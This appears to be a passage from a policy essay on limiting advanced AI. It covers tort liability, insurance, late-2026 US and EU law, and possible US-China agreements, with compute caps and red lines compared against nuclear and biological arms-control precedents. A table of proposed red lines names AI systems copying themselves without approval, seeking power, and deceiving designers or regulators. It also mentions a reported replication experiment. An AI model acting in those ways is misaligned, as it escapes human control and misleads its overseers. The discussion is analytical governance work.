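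Aguirre writes that liability is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks from a new technology, and he expects regulation to take over. His main argument for liability is that governments can act on it sooner, because developers are already liable for some harms and a law could clarify the rules without detailed technical standards. By contrast, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives liability the leading role.

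### Proof, secrecy and lost benefits

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove that a particular system caused the harm. If somebody released an engineered virus, investigators might never learn which model had helped, or whether any had. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that courts struggle to establish causation even in healthcare, where people supervise the AI directly, and argues that developers must document their work comprehensively. Once a victim has identified the model, joint liability means they need not work out which company in the chain was responsible for the flaw.

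Aguirre expects developers to keep better records so that they can claim safe harbours, but Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing new risks. The law would probably have to require companies to search their own logs for incidents, as a ban on breakouts would.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer under strict liability pays for all the harm its model does but receives only part of the benefit. If it must pay whenever somebody misuses advice on medicine doses, it will train the model to refuse too many legitimate questions. Weil would correct this with subsidies, but Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular situations, which no government is likely to manage.

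This argument is persuasive against strict liability for all AI, but less so against Aguirre's version. The developer of a model that only advises a doctor could claim the passive safe harbour. The cost would fall mostly on autonomous general agents, the systems Aguirre wants companies to hesitate over.

Courts also have limited reach. A foreign developer with no assets in the United States could ignore an American judgment, even if its model had harmed people there.

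### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money and give insurers a reason to inspect AI companies, but the possible losses far exceed the available cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as the amount of damages that insurers could feasibly cover fully or mostly. In the earlier example of a $50 billion accident, the developer would have to pay the remaining $30 billion.

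Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. They normally set prices from past losses, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Ramakrishnan adds that general-purpose models are especially hard to insure because people can misuse them in many ways.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes adapting the liability rules for nuclear power, which raised a similar problem, to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a fixed limit, and would have to carry insurance. The limit would be well above what a developer could pay from its own funds. Liability would also be exclusive, so only the developer would pay, even if other companies had contributed to the accident. This reduces litigation and keeps premiums down, because insurers don't have to cover several companies for the same accident.

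Aguirre's scheme differs on both points because it spreads liability across the companies involved and sets no maximum. A limit on damages makes sense for an industry that a government wants to keep going, but it is an odd fit for a plan to stop AGI, because developers would know in advance that they won't pay in full for the worst outcomes.

According to Harvard College's (2026) advertisement for a talk by Weil, he would set insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Such a requirement could act as a ban, because nobody could legally run a highly autonomous general system if no insurer would cover it. Insurers would then be judging the system in advance, which liability was supposed to avoid, and using the same unreliable tests as a regulator.

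*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes protecting developers who join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over harm done by users who misuse their models. Aguirre's safe harbours, by contrast, mostly reward developers for limiting what their systems can do.

### The law in late 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. A victim must show that the product was defective but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not single out systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, so it gives developers no special reason to remove one of those properties.

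The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated liability rules triggered by a single dangerous ability. They would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

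According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. California has barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. A federal court in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case leaves open whether product liability applies to AI developers.

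Several bills would go further:

- The AI LEAD Act would create federal product liability claims against AI developers, including some based on strict liability (The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) summarises it).
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
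- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers strictly liable, as the title of EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* indicates.

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules, but that legal experts doubt those laws are strong enough. According to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), the White House has also recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. States would then not hold a developer liable if a terrorist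 used its AI to design a biological weapon, one of the main harms the Future of Life Institute wants its bill to cover.

Congress could also block such a bill before any state adopts it. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

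## Which kind of limit the United States and China could agree on

National laws don't bind other countries, so any plan to prevent superintelligence eventually needs the United States and China, which build the strongest models, to accept the same limit. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar choice during the Cold War and tried both kinds. One treaty capped the size of nuclear tests, and another banned a category of weapon based on its purpose.

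### The cap on nuclear tests

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit, but they did not ratify the treaty until 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

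American scientists estimated Soviet yields from the seismic waves that reached distant instruments. The relation is roughly:

seismic magnitude ≈ a + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The value of *a* depends on the rock under the test site. The hot rock beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the cold, hard rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. If *a* is 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan, using the Nevada value overestimates Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or almost three. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 440. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought it was complying.

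The two governments settled the argument by experiment in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a test on site with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can calculate the yield from how fast this happens. A new protocol, signed in 1990, let each side take such measurements whenever the other planned a test above 50 kilotons.

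The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests gave the United States and the Soviet Union, though hostile to each other, something they could measure together, and inspectors came later. But the limit was also high enough for both sides to keep developing new warheads. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP might have been easy to sign for the same reason.

A cap on training compute would be harder to monitor than a limit on nuclear tests. A nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, whereas a training run only uses electricity, as any busy data centre does, and a developer can divide it among several sites. The cap would also become less restrictive over time, because a FLOP produces more capability every year, whereas a kiloton did the same damage in 1990 as in 1974. If training methods improve threefold a year and the cap takes 16 years to ratify, a run at the cap would by then match one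 that used 43 million times as much compute when the leaders signed.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A laboratory may grow anthrax to make a vaccine, but the same culture is illegal if the laboratory intends it for a bomb.

The Biological Weapons Convention required little new of the United States, because Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. It set no numerical limits and did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

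The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then built an enormous biological weapons programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

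A ban based on purpose is weak when nobody can inspect the laboratories. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the US rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of drug companies and its own defensive research. Rules about what AI developers intend have the same weakness, since researchers who train a model to find software flaws may plan to fix them or to exploit them. AI companies and armies would also object that inspections could expose their secrets.

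However, some AI red lines depend much less on purpose. For example, whether a model copied itself to another server is a question of fact. A government that feared losing control of such a system would also have a selfish reason not to build one, even if nobody were checking. It would have no such reason to give up a system that hacks on command, because its army might want one. Red lines against loss of control are therefore more likely to survive without inspectors than red lines against misuse, as long as both governments believe the danger is real.

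### The red lines scientists agreed in Beijing

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Words open to dispute |
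|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems at least as able, without human approval and help | "explicit" approval |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence too far | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Make it much easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause heavy losses | "serious" losses |
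| Deception | Keep misleading its designers or regulators about the other four | "consistently" |

The first line would let a company use AI to build its next model if a person approved and took part. Developers could also dispute whether a test shows that a model crossed the line. In 2024, a Fudan University team announced that AI had crossed the replication line, but the team had told its models to copy themselves, and a developer could call that approval. GPT-6 Astra probably already crosses the fourth line because of its hacking skills.

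Besides proposing red lines, the scientists asked governments to register models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds" and to keep products out of their markets unless an international audit had approved the rules in the developer's country. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a red line. The statement gives no figure for the compute threshold, which it treats as a way to find the systems that need testing.

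### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents have promised much less than the scientists asked for.

| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, California, November 2023 | Agreement to hold government talks |
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue, as announced by China |
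| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in major military decisions, as described by the US |

The Lima statement sets a red line on how AI is used. It does not restrict any model or training run, and it did not require either country to change anything it was known to be doing. Neither country can verify the other's compliance, because an outsider cannot see whether a person or a program decided to launch a missile.

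After the Beijing summit in May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced that the two leaders had agreed to talks on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement, and that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. The leaders also endorsed "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) found that the two governments used the phrase in different senses, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

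Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25 produced the first joint arrangements on AI under Trump. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents. The American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

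This difference in names would matter in a treaty. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Xi agreed to the term. The Chinese list still uses "AI". If the two governments promised not to build superintelligence, the American term would cover every chatbot unless the treaty defined it.

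Trump has opposed international control of AI throughout. He told the UN General Assembly that week that he was against a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. During the visit he said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In November Trump rejected global AI regulation again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

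The two leaders nevertheless met there on November 19 and reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the Lima statement because it covers conventional weapons, but Bessent did not define "major". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed superintelligence without defining it.

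Before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

### China's proposals

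China has proposed more international governance than the US, but its proposals contain no compute cap. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for AI to remain under human control and for risk-based testing. It also demanded an equal right for all countries to develop AI, and opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of technology. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai.

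Many of China's partners are poorer countries that want access to AI more than limits on it. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. A cap that kept those countries from ever training a large model would be awkward for a government that promises them equal rights. A ban on systems that escape human control would not conflict with that promise.

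Chinese commentators mostly argue for both cooperation and competition. According to the South China Morning Post's *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, a People's Daily commentary rejects dividing AI into rival spheres of influence and says the two powers should govern it jointly. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the May summit made the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

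### Export controls as a one-sided compute limit

The US already limits Chinese compute without China's consent. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The department's main measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it handles. The 2023 version of the rules restricted any chip that scored 4,800 or more. An Nvidia A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, and an H100 scores almost 16,000.

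This measure limits the speed of each chip, not the FLOP in a training run. A Chinese company with enough permitted chips, or enough time, could still legally train a model of any size. It could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The US moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

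The controls slow Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. To apply the rule, cloud companies will have to know who their customers are and how much computing each one uses. Inspectors would need the same information to enforce a cap, but the US currently collects it about only one side.

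Because of that history, a compute cap would look to Beijing like a more permanent form of the export controls, particularly if the US keeps those controls while both countries obey the cap. China's internet regulator also summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold there. The chips in Aguirre's plan would have an actual backdoor, because they would need regular permission from a remote governor to keep running. China would presumably want to hold some of the keys and inspect the design.

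The controls also make the supply chain less useful to the inspectors who would rely on it. Asia Times describes a Chinese consensus that more restrictions only push companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may buy with a licence, because it was building its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. Once it catches up, an agency could no longer track nearly every advanced chip by monitoring a handful of factories outside China.

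On the other hand, the controls give the US something to trade. It could offer H200s or better chips in return for inspections, and withdraw the offer if China broke the agreement. So far neither side seems close to such a deal. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips and export controls among the disputes that the November meeting left unresolved.

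### What an equal cap would cost each government

GPT-6 Astra, an American model, took about 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, took about 9.7 × 10^24. If these are typical of the best models in each country, an equal cap on training compute would restrict the United States well before it restricted China.

| Cap | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Just below the cap | Could grow about 100-fold |
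| 10^26 FLOP | 9 times over | Could grow about 10-fold |
| 10^25 FLOP | 90 times over | Just below the cap |
| 10^24 FLOP | 900 times over | Almost 10 times over |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would force American companies to stop scaling up their training runs almost at once. A Chinese company whose largest run grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI assumes for the biggest runs, could keep scaling up for about three years. Trump says he wants to keep America's lead, so he would have little reason to accept that cap unless he thought the next American model was dangerous.

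The rule for existing models could reverse the advantage. If a cap at 10^25 let everyone keep the models they had, American companies would still have Astra, and China could not legally train an equal until better methods made that possible under the cap. That would take about four years if methods improved threefold a year and two if they improved tenfold. If the agreement instead made companies withdraw models above the cap, most of the American lead would disappear immediately.

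China could object even to a cap that looked equal, because a country with ten times as many chips could train ten legal models at once, or run ten times as many copies of each. Limiting the total number of chips would deal with that, but the two governments would have to agree on shares. The naval powers agreed on shares of battleships in 1922, when Japan accepted three for every five American ones, but in 1934 Japan announced that it was leaving the treaty. China has also long refused formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

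Both governments would have reasons to object to inspections. MIRI's draft treaty would put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's large data centres, which also hold military work and customers' private files. The US would worry about theft of its models. China would have to reveal how many smuggled chips it has. Outsiders already know a fair amount about American data centres from building permits and company announcements, so a full count would probably reveal more about China.

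### What red lines would cost them

A red line is much easier to endorse than a compute cap. Neither government wants an AI system that copies itself across the internet against orders, and promising to prevent one does not reveal where anybody's chips are. A red line also treats the leader and the follower alike on paper, though a ban on automated AI research would bind the US sooner in practice, because its companies are probably closer to automating that research.

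A promise of "human control" would require little of either country, which is also the reason to doubt it. The phrase could mean that a commander approves each strike, that a person can switch the system off, or simply that the state controls the companies. A military hacking agent that attacked foreign power stations on orders would satisfy all three definitions. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a long-running dialogue in which each side has published three reports on AI terminology. No shared red line could be enforced without this work.

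Arms-control specialists have the same complaint about nuclear declarations. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war but did not commit to any reductions. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the statement but said "we need much more than rhetoric".

Some supporters of an AI agreement therefore want inspections from the start. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, would start with less and argue that the two governments first need a habit of talking. A channel for reporting incidents would help, but it would be of little use if each side reported only the incidents that the other had already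 discovered.

### Whether either side has a reason to hold back

Sceptics often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes about this in a personal capacity, thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to.

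In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Suppose your government values a world it leads at 1, a world with shared leadership at *m*, and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × *m*, so holding back is better whenever *m* is above about 0.56. If the rival races, your government does better by racing too, because finishing second is more dangerous and less rewarding.

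The answer depends heavily on how dangerous a government thinks racing is. With a risk of 5% from racing alone and 1% when both hold back, *m* would have to exceed 0.96. A president who believed those figures would race unless shared leadership was almost as good as American leadership. Carlsmith similarly notes that an actor that does not believe in the risk may race regardless and may not want an agreement.

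Under his model, a verifiable numerical cap is better than a declaration, because each side in a stag hunt needs to know what the other is doing. A red line that nobody can check does little to reassure a government that suspects its rival of racing in secret. But inspections cannot persuade a government that the danger exists. Shared tests and honest incident reports may do more than a cap to persuade it.

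Carlsmith supports preparing to slow AI down, but he also worries that many international schemes for doing so would concentrate power and that badly designed restraint could let authoritarian governments gain ground.

### Whether numbers follow red lines

Optimistically, the two countries could start with red lines and add numerical limits later. The history of chemical weapons gives this some support. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use but provided for no inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention added inspections and limits on quantities 68 years later, in 1993. It lets each country hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous agents, for permitted work such as research.

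Limits on nuclear testing came in roughly the same order, but for a different reason. In 1963 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests followed 11 years later. The ban was easier to check than the limit, because fallout drifts across borders. Verified limits never followed the ban on biological weapons.

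The order seems to matter less than whether somebody can measure compliance, and agreeing on a red line does not by itself provide a way to measure it. Tests for replication or hacking could eventually provide one, and shared testing methods of the kind Bessent described would be a start. Methods for measuring compute are further along, since a regulator can already count FLOP from chip records, but the two governments don't have permission to look at each other's records.

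The two countries could also agree on a compute threshold that requires notice, and leave a prohibition for later. In 1988 the US and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Under a similar agreement, each country could report any training run above 10^26 FLOP through the new incident channel. The reports would give each run's size and date without either country having to open its data centres to inspectors. Each side could compare the reports with satellite images and power use, and they could argue about the measurements before a ban depended on them.

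Such a notice would not cover small models or stop anything, but it would be more than Trump has offered. Any agreement in the next year or so is more likely to be another red line on military use. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Agreements that wait for enough countries

Leahy and Alfour propose conditional agreements on compute and other precursors, which would take effect only once enough countries had joined. Members could then put export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain level, and sanctions on those that "automate too much of their economy" or let general-purpose AI into their military chain of command. Inspectors could check whether a data centre exceeds the limit, but nobody has a test for how much automation is too much.

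The rule for which countries must ratify a treaty, and how many, can decide whether it ever takes effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries and came into force within about four years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, and 30 years later it is still not in force. The US and China are among those that have not ratified it.

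An AI treaty would work better if it took effect once its members held a set share of the world's AI chips, rather than once a set number of countries had joined, since 65 countries without advanced chips could join and change nothing. If the required share were 90%, the treaty could not take effect without the US, which has most of the chips. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar rule, which required members to account for 55% of industrialised nations' emissions. After the US refused to join, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, so Russia could bargain over its ratification.

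A list of countries would have to include the US and China, and ideally the countries that control the supply of chips. The chip maker TSMC is in Taiwan, and China would not accept Taiwan as a party to a treaty between states. Negotiators could avoid this problem by having the inspectors deal with TSMC as a company.

Countries could also obey the limit while they wait for the treaty to take effect, as the US and the Soviet Union did for 14 years with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. That worked partly because each could detect the other's explosions, even if they disagreed about the size. For a training cap, inspections would have to begin before the treaty took effect.
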